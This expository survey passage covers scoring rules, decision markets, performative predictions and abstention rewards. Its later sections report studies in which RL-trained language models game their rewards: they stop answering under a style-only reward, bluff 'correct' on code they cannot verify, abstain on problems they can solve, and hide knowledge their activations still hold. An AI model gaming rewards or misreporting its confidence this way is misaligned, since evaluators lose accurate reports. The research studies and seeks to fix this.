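Random choice removes the profit from lying about wind. Suppose the company chooses the favorite 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time. An honest trader now expects to gain 2/9 by correcting the solar forecast, even though the company will almost certainly choose wind. A trader who also claims that wind has no chance still expects to gain 2/9 on solar but expects to lose 2 × (2/5)², or 0.32, on wind, for an expected net loss of about 0.10.

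The company could make its choice nearly deterministic, but the rare payments would become very large. If it chooses solar with a probability of 1% and solar makes a loss, it owes the honest trader (2/3)/0.01, or about 67 points. At 0.1%, it owes about 667. If solar makes a profit, the trader owes the company the same amount. The average payment stays at 2/9, but *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of any option approaches zero. A company that can pay out at most 20 points must choose solar with a probability of at least 1/30. In this example, that lowers its overall chance of a profit by only about 0.2 percentage points.

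Choosing at random does much more harm if one of the options would be a disaster. It also works only if traders trust the decision maker to follow the draw. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who uses a market to choose between two developers, and who must sometimes hire the one expected to finish late. When the draw picks that developer, the manager has a strong incentive to ignore it. Traders who foresee this will assume the slower developer has no chance of being hired, so they will have no incentive to forecast that developer's work honestly.

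### Paying for a recommendation

Asymmetric rules can remove the need for random choice. Suppose the company asks one forecaster to name the better investment and state its chance of a profit, and then follows the advice. It deducts the Brier loss from the forecaster's pay but adds one point if the investment makes a profit. If the recommended investment has a chance p of a profit, an honest forecaster expects to gain p − p(1 − p) = p². That is 0.16 for wind and 0.11 for solar, so the forecaster does best by recommending wind and reporting 0.4.

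Chen and colleagues prove that rules of this kind exist whenever a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences over uncertain outcomes. This covers anyone who maximizes an expected value. Convexity matters because a forecaster's best expected score is always a convex function of the outcome probabilities, so that score can rank the options in the same order as the decision maker does.

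In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer treat the payment as a sale of shares in the project. In the example, reporting q means buying 2q shares for a total of q² points, and each share pays one point if the project makes a profit. The price of the next share rises as the forecaster buys more, reaching q after 2q shares. A forecaster who believes the probability of profit is 0.4 therefore stops at 0.8 shares, so the number bought reveals the belief.

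When there are more than two possible outcomes, the decision maker learns less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that always rewards the best recommendation can give a strict incentive to be honest about that recommendation's expected value, but not about the rest of the forecast. Suppose the best project could end in ten equally likely ways, while a worse one always ends in the same bad way. A bonus for predicting the exact ending would favor the worse project. The company can learn the expected profit, but it can't strictly reward an honest estimate of the risk of bankruptcy.

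*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a decision maker can avoid this limit if it knows that the expected values of any two options differ by more than some minimum. It can then add an accuracy bonus worth no more than that minimum, which is too small to make a worse option attractive. The impossibility result doesn't apply because it covers rules that must also work when two options are almost equally good.

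Paying for recommendations requires the decision maker to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers difficult in many settings. It also yields no trustworthy forecasts for the rejected options. When there are several forecasters, none of them can be allowed to profit if the project fails, so they can't bet against it. The payments also can't depend on how much someone's information changed the decision, so a forecaster who told the company nothing useful may earn as much as one who changed its mind. Both restrictions apply at least when any of the forecasters might hold information that points to any conclusion.

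### Tradable contracts and competing forecasters

The payments above are for submitted probabilities, but most traders are used to buying contracts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) keeps the random choice but replaces the scores with contracts. When the company has a 10% chance of choosing solar, a solar contract pays $10 if the company chooses solar and makes a profit, and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks solar has a 1/3 chance of a profit would value the contract at 0.1 × 1/3 × $10, or about 33 cents, so its price can still serve as a forecast.

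Wang and Pfeiffer prove that traders expect the same payoff as under the equivalent scoring rule, although the actual payoffs differ. Traders pay in advance and get no refund if the company chooses a different option. They cannot lose more than they paid, so nobody ends up owing 67 points. The company still has to fund the rare large payouts, and traders tie up money in options that it will probably reject.

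Hudson's proposal avoids random choice by making two or more forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. The decision maker judges each option by its most favorable forecast, then takes the option that looks best.

Suppose two forecasters both know that the chance of a profit is 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. If both claim that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and they tie. If one of them instead reported 2/5 for wind, the company would choose wind, and the honest forecaster's expected Brier loss would be 0.16 lower than the other's. Exaggerating also fails, because if one claims that solar has a 90% chance, the company chooses solar and the other has the lower expected loss by reporting 1/3. Neither gains by steering the company toward an option that is easy to predict, because that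 helps both equally.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where neither forecaster can gain by changing only their own report), the decision maker takes its preferred option and both forecasts for that option are honest. Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can achieve this only if it is zero-sum. Honest forecasts for the rejected options are optimal, but so are some false ones.

These proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the original problem can return if they don't. Suppose the company averages the two forecasts, another method Hudson analyzes. The first forecaster knows the true chances, while the second agrees about wind but believes 0.45 for solar. Honest reports average 0.39 for solar and 0.40 for wind, so the company chooses wind and the forecasters tie. If the first forecaster instead reports 0.3 for wind, the same kind of lie as in the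 decision market, the average for wind falls to 0.35 and the company chooses solar. The first forecaster then expects to beat the second by about 0.014.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker. Training was designed to account for how each forecast would change the decision. Under ordinary scoring, the networks became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all eight, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum scoring prevented this. It also worked when the competing forecasts differed because they came from copies of one network, each with random parts removed. This is only weak evidence about forecasters with different information, because the copies had learned from the same data.

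### When honest forecasts point to the wrong choice

A decision market can give bad advice even if every trader is honest. Its prices forecast what will happen in the cases where the decision maker takes an option. The decision maker wants to know what taking the option would cause, which may be different.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes this objection to futarchy, Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets, using the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin are less likely to die, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Someone who thinks the vitamin does nothing should still forecast a lower risk of death for a person with a high level. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight warns that conditional markets share the problems of observational studies unless their designers take care. According to *Prediction Markets are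 Confounded*, such confounding could lead a society governed by futarchy to make the wrong decision.

Hanson has long acknowledged the problem and calls it decision selection bias. The main example in *Decision Selection Bias* is a company that must decide whether to dismiss its CEO. In a simple version, the company is in one of two equally likely situations. The traders don't know which, but the board will when it decides.

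| Situation | Share price if the CEO goes | Share price if the CEO stays | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $80 | Dismisses the CEO |
| Second | $110 | $120 | Keeps the CEO |

On average, the shares would be worth $105 if the CEO were dismissed and $100 if the CEO were kept. But traders know that a dismissal would indicate the first situation, and that keeping the CEO would indicate the second. Their honest forecasts are therefore $100 if the CEO is dismissed and $120 if the CEO is kept. Someone who took the difference between these prices as the effect of the decision would conclude that keeping the CEO adds $20 to the share price.

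Hanson notes that this bias arises only when the decision relies on information that the prices don't reflect. His example is a deliberate worst case, and after trying other relationships between the two values, he concludes that the problem is rare. He bases that conclusion on hypothetical distributions, so it provides little evidence of how often real boards know more than traders.

One of Hanson's remedies is to let insiders trade, so that the prices reflect what they know. Another is for the board to commit to following the prices. Its choice then no longer reveals which situation the company is in, and honest forecasts become $105 and $100. But Othman and Sandholm showed that traders can profit by lying when a decision maker always follows the prices, so this solution to the causal problem brings back the incentive problem.

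Prices can also be too high when traders expect new information before the decision. Suppose a market will decide whether to launch a drug, traders think it has a 60% chance of working, and trial results will come out before the market closes. If the trial fails, the price will collapse, the company won't launch the drug, and the market will refund all bets. So a trader would pay almost $1 today for a contract that pays $1 if the drug works. Hanson recommends announcing a short period in which prices will determine the decision, and paying more for information just before that period starts.

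Random choice can solve both problems. If the draw depends only on the final forecasts, it works like a randomized trial, and the decision maker's private information can't affect it. In 2006, Hanson suggested rolling two dice and letting a coin flip decide the policy if both show a one. Market prices that apply only in that case would estimate the policy's effect. *Decision Selection Bias* proposes a milder option, which is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise accept.

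A commenter asked whether the market would also have to condition on the rejection being random, and in the CEO example it would. If the company randomly blocks 5% of dismissals, the forecast for keeping the CEO falls only from $120 to $118, because the board still chose to keep the CEO in most of the cases where the CEO stays. A separate forecast for blocked dismissals would be $80, which is the right figure to compare with $100 when the board wants a dismissal. This condition matters less if traders are almost sure that the company will accept a change, because then most rejections are random.

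### Forecasts for each possible response

Conditional forecasts can also help when people's reactions to a forecast change the outcome. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified pandemic in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 1/2. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads officials to prevent the outbreak and a low one leads them to allow it. The forecaster can instead give two correct forecasts, a chance of 0 with distancing and 1 without it. This works when the forecast affects the outbreak only through distancing.

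A correct answer then exists, but the scoring rule may still reward a false one. Boeken and colleagues distinguish two standards. A forecast is observationally correct if it is right about every response that can still happen once people have seen it. It is counterfactually correct if it is also right about the responses it rules out. For example, a traffic forecaster might falsely predict a terrible jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict, and give an accurate forecast for another road. Every driver then takes the other road, so the forecast is observationally correct but not counterfactually correct. The same is true of the forecast from the trader who lied about wind.

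Some decision makers give forecasters a reason to misstate the chances of the option that gets chosen. Suppose a funder can support one of two projects, with chances of success of 50% and 90%. It rejects the second project if the forecast for it is 85% or higher, because it assumes such a project can find money elsewhere. Honest forecasts lead it to fund the first project, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 84% for the second project, the funder supports that one and the expected loss falls to about 0.09. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules can't guarantee even observational correctness if the decision maker may respond to forecasts however it likes. Choosing every option with some positive probability isn't enough unless the scores also take those probabilities into account.

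One repair removes the reward for predictability. Of the two parts of the expected Brier loss, (q − p)² and p(1 − p), only the first measures misreporting. If the same forecast applies to n similar cases with the same response, and a share m of them turn out yes, the scorer can charge

(m − q)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

On average this equals (q − p)², so an honest forecaster expects a loss of zero whichever response follows, and gains nothing by steering people toward an easy case. Lying about a response that never happens is still not penalized. The method needs at least two outcomes for each response that does happen, so it can't score a forecast of a single election.

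### Forecasts that change the event itself

A false forecast about wind changes which investment's result the company observes, but not either investment's chance of a profit. Choosing at random works because those chances stay fixed and the scorer adjusts for which result is observed. A published forecast of a bank run can change the chance of a run, and there is no missing result to adjust for.

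Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast a fixed point if the event has the stated probability once people have seen the forecast. In their bank-run example, a forecast of q leads to a run with probability

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

This has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows the expected Brier loss for these reports and two others.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier loss |
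|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.054 |

The best report is 1. It is slightly wrong, and it makes a run almost certain when an honest forecast of 0.1 was available.

At a fixed point, a small change in the report barely reduces accuracy, because the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the error. But the change also makes the event more or less predictable, roughly in proportion to its size. The slope of the expected loss at the fixed point is f′(q) · (1 − 2q), which is zero only if the forecast has no local influence or the fixed point is 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases, even if the event has only one fixed point. They also show that when the influence varies smoothly and at random, the best report is almost never a fixed point,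 leaving aside reports of 0 or 1.

Under the Brier score, if raising the forecast by 10 points moves the event's probability by at most 2 points, the best report is off by at most 10 points. For yes/no questions, a scorer who knows such a limit on the forecaster's influence can make the error arbitrarily small by using an exponential scoring rule, but these rules reward accuracy very unevenly. For example, if the influence could be as strong as 5 points for every 10 and the scorer wants errors of at most 1 point, accuracy near 2/3 counts over 4,000 times as much as accuracy near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that incentives vary exponentially under every rule with this guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

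The problem disappears if the forecaster treats the outcome probabilities as given while choosing its report. A model that is repeatedly retrained on the results of its last forecast does this, and under suitable conditions its forecasts converge to a fixed point. In the bank example, forecasts that start below 0.6 converge to 0.1, and those that start above 0.6 converge to 0.9. Both final forecasts are honest, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Hudson warns that models might still learn to exploit their influence, for example if developers keep the models that score best once deployed.

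Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asks instead whether a forecaster will report the probability the event had before the forecast. In one model, the forecast pulls the event's probability part of the way toward itself. For example, a prediction of inflation may lead people to buy early, which pushes up prices. If the probability starts at 0.7 and moves 20% of the way to the forecast, the best report under the Brier score is about 0.77, and the probability rises to 0.71. In another model, extreme forecasts push the probability toward 0.5. For example, a candidate's supporters may stay home because victory seems certain. The best report is then less than 0.7.

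Chan proves that in both models, under any strictly proper rule that treats yes and no alike, the original probability is the best report only when it is 0, 0.5 or 1. Fines for misreporting don't change this if the expected fine grows smoothly from zero, because a tiny misreport adds almost nothing to the expected fine. Such fines do bring the best report closer to the original probability. In the inflation example, an expected fine of five times the squared misreport lowers the best report to about 0.707.

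A flat fee combined with such fines makes the original probability the best report, because the forecaster can then affect only the fine. But this works only if the auditor is more likely to catch forecasts that are further from the original probability, so the auditor must already have some information about that probability. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

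## Forecasters that choose what gets checked

Traders in a decision market influence the company's decision, and therefore which outcome it observes. Forecasters can often control what counts toward their score more directly, by skipping a question, saying "I don't know", or giving an answer that nobody can check.

### Picking the easy questions

Forecasting sites usually let members choose their questions. Ranking members by average Brier loss gives them a reason to avoid hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen proved that a member whose average loss is p(1 − p), with p below 0.5, should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly.

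To see why, suppose the member has n scored forecasts with an average loss of A. A new question with an expected loss of L changes the expected average to (nA + L)/(n + 1), which is below A only if L is below A. On a question with probability x, even an honest forecast has an expected loss of x(1 − x). This is highest at x = 0.5 and falls to 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, so it is below p(1 − p) only if x is less than p or greater than 1 − p.

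A member with an average of 0.16, for example, has a p of 0.2 and should skip any question whose probability they put between 20% and 80%. Because 0.16 is the square of 0.4, any forecast between 40% and 60% will raise, and so worsen, this member's average whether the answer is yes or no.

The range to skip also grows as the member follows the advice. Suppose a site's questions have probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a member knows each probability. Answering every question gives an average loss of 0.167, so the member should skip those with probabilities between 0.21 and 0.79. Answering only the rest lowers the average to 0.09, and the member should now skip everything between 0.10 and 0.90. The best average comes from answering only questions that are practically certain.

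The forecasts the member submits remain honest, because the choice to skip doesn't depend on the outcome. But the site gets no forecasts on its most uncertain questions, and its rankings partly reward members for their choice of questions.

Comparing forecasters on the same question makes rankings fairer. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier loss of the crowd's median forecast. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes. Neither adjustment changes the best report, as long as the report doesn't affect the amount subtracted. But if the site averages the adjusted scores, members still have a reason to skip some questions. If the crowd says 5% and a member knows the event won't happen, reporting 0 beats the crowd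 by only 0.0025, which would lower the average of someone who usually beats it by 0.05.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) also divides by the spread of scores on each question. This may be fine for ranking people afterward, but a reward computed this way would weight the outcomes unequally, as in AlphaBet's training.

A site can instead add up the scores relative to the crowd. Any expected improvement then raises the total, so a member who knows more than the crowd has no reason to skip. Some versions also reward members who know nothing. Suppose two other members report 0.2 and 0.6, and the site compares each member's squared error with the average squared error of the others. If the answer is yes, someone who copies the crowd's average forecast of 0.4 has an error of 0.36, while the others average 0.40. If the answer is no, the errors are 0.16 and 0.20. The copier gains 0.04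 either way, because the squared error of an average forecast is never more than the average squared error. Comparing members with the crowd's combined forecast gives a copier a score of exactly zero.

Metaculus used a different formula in 2021 that also rewarded making many forecasts. One of the paper's authors, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought a new member could reach the top 100 within a few months by always copying the community median. Copying also makes the crowd's forecast slow to react to news, because people who copy tend not to update.

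Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring members to answer every question, or filling in the crowd's median wherever a member hasn't answered. Filling in the median makes everyone's average cover the same questions. A member who believes x when the median is m then expects answering to lower their loss by (x − m)². If the median is 0.3 and the member believes 0.5, the expected reduction is 0.04, whereas under an ordinary average, answering would usually worsen their score. The drawback is that members earn no extra credit for being the first to forecast a question.

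The site could remove the reason for skipping questions without knowing anything about the skipped ones. It could award 0.25 − (q − y)² for each forecast q with outcome y and add up the results. An honest forecaster who believes the probability is x expects a score of (x − 0.5)², which is never negative, so answering is never worse on average than skipping. The totals still wouldn't measure skill fairly, since members with easier questions would score higher.

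### What silence should earn

A language model can avoid a question by saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposed giving such replies a fixed payoff and stating the payoffs in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected payoff for answering is

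c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only if c, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A threshold of zero gives the usual right-or-wrong reward, which favors guessing. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses an equivalent version that gives 1 point for a right answer, t for silence and 0 for a wrong answer.

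Declining to answer therefore amounts to reporting that the chance of being right is below t, and the scorer can score that report without knowing the correct answer. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both do best by answering.

Averaging over many thresholds recovers the exact probability. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, have the model give an answer and a confidence q. The model counts as answering at every threshold below q and as silent at every threshold above it. They rescale the payoffs to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for silence at threshold t, which leaves the best choice unchanged. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the payoffs are as follows:

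| | From thresholds below q | From thresholds above q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | q | q − q² | 2q − q² |
| Wrong answer | −q | q − q² | −q² |

The total is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence. The payment for recommending an investment has the same formula, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence. Giving some thresholds more weight produces other proper rules, and emphasizing thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a version of the logarithmic score.

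Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with this reward. On 100 very hard problems, its stated confidence had a Brier loss of 0.161, against 0.518 for the same model trained only on whether its answers were right. Both models were right on less than 40% of the problems. The first model's confidence was informative, since always stating its average accuracy would have given a loss of about 0.24. The improvement carried over only partly to factual questions, where the loss fell from 0.762 before training to 0.341. The model was right on only 6% of those questions, and always stating 6% would have given a loss of about 0.05.

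### Training models to respect a threshold

Wu and colleagues also tried putting the threshold in the prompt and rewarding the model with the matching payoffs, but the model's rate of silence barely depended on the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, attribute this failure largely to dividing rewards by their spread, which also caused trouble in AlphaBet. Suppose half the attempts at a question are wrong and the other half are silent. After the division, silence counts as +1 and a wrong answer as −1, whether the penalty was 0.1 points or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that include all three kinds of attempt (right, wrong and silent), and those were rare.

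He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down all the payoffs at high thresholds as training went on, to keep the large penalties from dominating. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model left unanswered rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy when it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% that the highest threshold requires.

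Without such training, a model's silence can depend far more on the wording of its instructions than on the payoffs. Moon tested 12 versions of four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of silence from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

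Training can also make a model abstain more often than would maximize its score. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on grade-school math problems, of which it could initially solve about 70%. With a penalty of 9.4 points for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above about 0.90. After training, the model responded "I don't know" to at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training. A model that maximized its score would have answered those. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) likewise finds that training with such scores can drift toward answering nothing instead of settling at the threshold.

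How well the fixed payoff for saying "I don't know" works also depends on whether the grader catches wrong answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model graded with an answer key learned to say "I don't know" 38% of the time and gave wrong answers 16% of the time. With the same payoff but a lenient automated judge, it said "I don't know" 17% of the time and gave wrong answers 33% of the time.

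### A reward that ignores the answer

Models can also stop answering when the reward doesn't depend on whether they answer. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes/no legal questions with a reward based only on style, measured by citations, legal jargon and length. The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

| | Before training | After training |
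|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy on all 320 questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy on questions it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

An evaluator who scored only the completed answers would have concluded that the model had improved. The last figure is based on only about 35 answers, so the apparent gain could easily be chance, but the collapse in the other two rows is not in doubt.

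Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and prove that never answering is an optimal response to their reward. The proof assumes that a reply can be just as long and full of jargon without an answer as with one. Under that assumption, not answering only matches the reward for answering. It gets a higher reward only if replies with answers tend to be shorter or plainer.

A simpler explanation is that the length limit cut off the answer, which had to come last. Replies could be at most 256 tokens long, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. In the second half of training, replies averaged 250 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet separate this explanation from a learned preference for silence, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would help to do so.

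The suggested fixes are to ask for the answer first, cap the reward for length and penalize replies without an answer. The penalty depends only on whether an answer is present, so it would not discourage a model from always saying yes. To discourage that, the reward must include correctness, with enough weight to outweigh style. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 for style, while typical replies late in training scored about 1.0, so a correct answer would have to add more than about 2 points for the short reply to outscore them.

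### Claims that no test can confirm

Sometimes only one of a model's possible answers can be checked. Bottman and Oblomkov study a model that must say whether a short Python program is buggy or correct. To call it buggy, the model must supply an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm the failure. No finite set of tests can generally confirm that a program is correct, since it might fail on an untested input.

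A model earns b points for answering "correct" on any program, r points for answering "buggy" with a valid counterexample, and nothing if its counterexample fails. Calling a buggy program correct is a bluff that always earns b. If the model finds a valid counterexample with probability s, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns s · r on average, so honesty earns more than bluffing only if the payoff ratio s · r/b is greater than 1. One of the models initially succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts, so with b at 0.3, r would have to be more than about 0.41.

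To find out whether this ratio predicts bluffing, they trained two code models at several ratios. They knew which programs had bugs but did not use this to set the reward for "correct", so that each buggy program would stand in for one whose bug the tests miss. The table shows the results at the end of training, with one run per model at each ratio.

| Payoff ratio | Qwen coder: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen coder: correct programs called correct | Phi-3.5: buggy programs called buggy | Phi-3.5: correct programs called correct |
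|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 0.95, both models learned to call almost everything correct. At 3, they called about half of the correct programs buggy.

The expected payoffs may explain why both extremes fail. "Correct" earns b whatever the truth, so it works like a fixed payoff for staying silent. A model that gives a program a probability d of having a bug expects d · s · r from looking for a counterexample. "Buggy" therefore has the higher expected payoff only if d is greater than b / (s · r), which is 1 divided by the payoff ratio. At a ratio of 0.95, no probability is high enough. At 2 the threshold is 50%, and at 3 it is 33%, which favors calling many correct programs buggy.

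Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the pattern to spillover between the two rewards. Rewarding the model for calling sound programs "correct" also makes it more likely to call buggy ones correct, and rewarding "buggy" has the reverse effect. They measured this spillover before training and calculated that accuracy on correct programs would start to fall at a ratio of about 2.2. The spillover also explains why, at a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder's bug detection rate fell to zero before recovering to 39%. When they trained it only on buggy programs at that ratio, the dip disappeared, but within 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy.

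### Why checking can rescue honesty

The ratio can also change during training, because a model that keeps looking for counterexamples may get better at finding them. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared two rewards on logic puzzles in which the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. Answering "doesn't follow" and listing everything that does follow corresponded to answering "buggy" and giving a counterexample. The first rewarded "doesn't follow" only if a checker accepted the list. The second ignored the list and rewarded that answer at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same expected reward at the start, but only the first gave more as the model got better at making these lists.

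At a starting payoff ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker dipped and then recovered, ending with the model giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where the conclusion didn't follow. In all four lottery runs, that share fell to 1% or less. With the checker, the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the ratio above 1 before honest attempts died out. At a starting ratio of 0.80, honest attempts died out before the ratio could rise above 1, and every run with the checker collapsed. In the study's seven setups, including the code models and the math problems, no run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse.

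Bottman and Oblomkov also built a simple model of this race between improvement and bluffing. For harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, the model predicted that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering, and they recorded this prediction before the runs finished. None of the three runs recovered, but at the end 20% to 47% of their verdicts were honest, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery.

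The collapsed models' internal activations still carried information about the correct answers. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. The same classifier still ranked the puzzles almost correctly in the collapsed models, even though these models now answered "follows" to nearly every puzzle.

A developer who knows the success rate can set the payoff ratio to 2, so that the more likely verdict earns the higher expected reward. Without that knowledge, no reward based only on the counterexample test can do this. Suppose one model thinks a program has a 40% chance of a bug and is sure it could find a counterexample if there were one. Another thinks the chance is 80% but would find a counterexample only half the time. Both expect to produce a valid counterexample with 40% probability, so the same answer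 is best for both, although the first should say "correct" and the second "buggy". The developer can estimate success rates on programs with planted bugs, but has to repeat the measurement as the model improves.

Requiring proof for both answers avoids the problem when such proof is possible. In the logic puzzles, the model could also prove that a conclusion followed, and it stayed at least 90% honest throughout runs that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. For most programs, a developer would instead need a more demanding way to establish correctness, and could apply it to a random sample of the "correct" verdicts.

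Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that such outside information is necessary. If a checker accepts both right and wrong answers, its records look the same whichever of the accepted answers are wrong. No training method that relies only on those records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sometimes reducing correct answers too. In their experiments, auditing whether some of the accepted answers were actually correct was enough to reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers.

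## Random grading errors and how to correct for them

Graders also make mistakes. A clerk may misread a date, a news report may be false, or a language model may mark a wrong answer as right. Suppose the grader randomly records a true no as yes with probability e0 and a true yes as no with probability e1, whatever the forecaster reported. (Mistakes that the forecaster can cause need different remedies.) Random errors change the best report differently from how unresolved questions do, but a scorer who knows both rates can correct for them.

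### How errors squeeze the best report

Only the recorded outcome affects the score, so under any strictly proper rule the best report is the probability that the grader records a yes. This happens when the answer is yes and the grader gets it right, or when the answer is no and the grader gets it wrong. The total probability is

p · (1 − e1) + (1 − p) · e0 = e0 + J · p,

where J = 1 − e0 − e1 is the grader's net reliability, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdict is unrelated to the truth.

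Suppose e0 is 0.05 and e1 is 0.15, so J is 0.8. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 minimizes expected Brier loss by reporting 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.77. Honestly reporting 0.9 would raise the expected loss by 0.13², or about 0.017.

The table compares this grader with a more careful one, who leaves a question unresolved whenever the first would have made a mistake.

| Real probability | Best report if the grader makes mistakes | Best report if the grader leaves those questions unresolved |
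|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.842 | 0.989 |

The missing answers act as outcome weights of 0.85 for yes and 0.95 for no, which lowers the log-odds of every forecast by 0.11. This hardly changes the probabilities in confident forecasts. The grader's mistakes confine all reports to the range from e0 to 1 − e1, here 0.05 to 0.85. Even someone certain of a yes should report 0.85, because the grader marks 15% of yeses as no. In log-odds, the mistakes lower a belief of 0.5 by 0.20 and a belief of 0.99 by 2.92, and raise a belief of 0.01 by 1.81.

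False alarms distort forecasts of rare events the most. If an event has a true probability of one in a thousand, and the grader wrongly records about 5% of non-events as having happened, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 5%.

A scorer who knows the error rates can recover the belief behind a score-maximizing report q as (q − e0)/J, which turns 0.77 back into 0.90. This is impossible when J is 0, because the best report is then e0 for every belief. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) proves that the recorded outcome is independent of the truth exactly when e0 and e1 add up to 1.

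If the grader's two error rates add up to more than 1, J is negative and the recovery formula still works. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, shows that a judge who picks the better of two answers 30% of the time is as informative as one who does so 70% of the time, since the scorer can reverse the verdicts. The scorer needs some correctly labeled cases to tell which kind of judge it has.

### A score that cancels the errors

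Converting reports afterward works only if forecasters have adjusted for the errors. An honest report of 0.9 would convert to an impossible 1.06. Liu and Chen instead change the score so that honesty is best. They call the result a surrogate score, and it adapts a method for training models on unreliable labels. For any strictly proper rule S, the scorer awards

[(1 − e0) · S(q, 1) − e1 · S(q, 0)] / J if the grader records yes, and

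[(1 − e1) · S(q, 0) − e0 · S(q, 1)] / J if the grader records no.

To check this, suppose the true answer is yes. The grader then records yes with probability 1 − e1 and no with probability e1. In the average of the two scores, S(q, 0) appears once with the coefficient −e1(1 − e1)/J and once with +e1(1 − e1)/J, so it cancels. The coefficient of S(q, 1) is [(1 − e0)(1 − e1) − e0 · e1]/J. The bracket simplifies to 1 − e0 − e1, which is J, so the average is exactly S(q, 1). The same steps give S(q, 0) when the true answer is no. The expected surrogate score therefore equals the expected score from a perfect grader, and the honest report is again the only optimal one.

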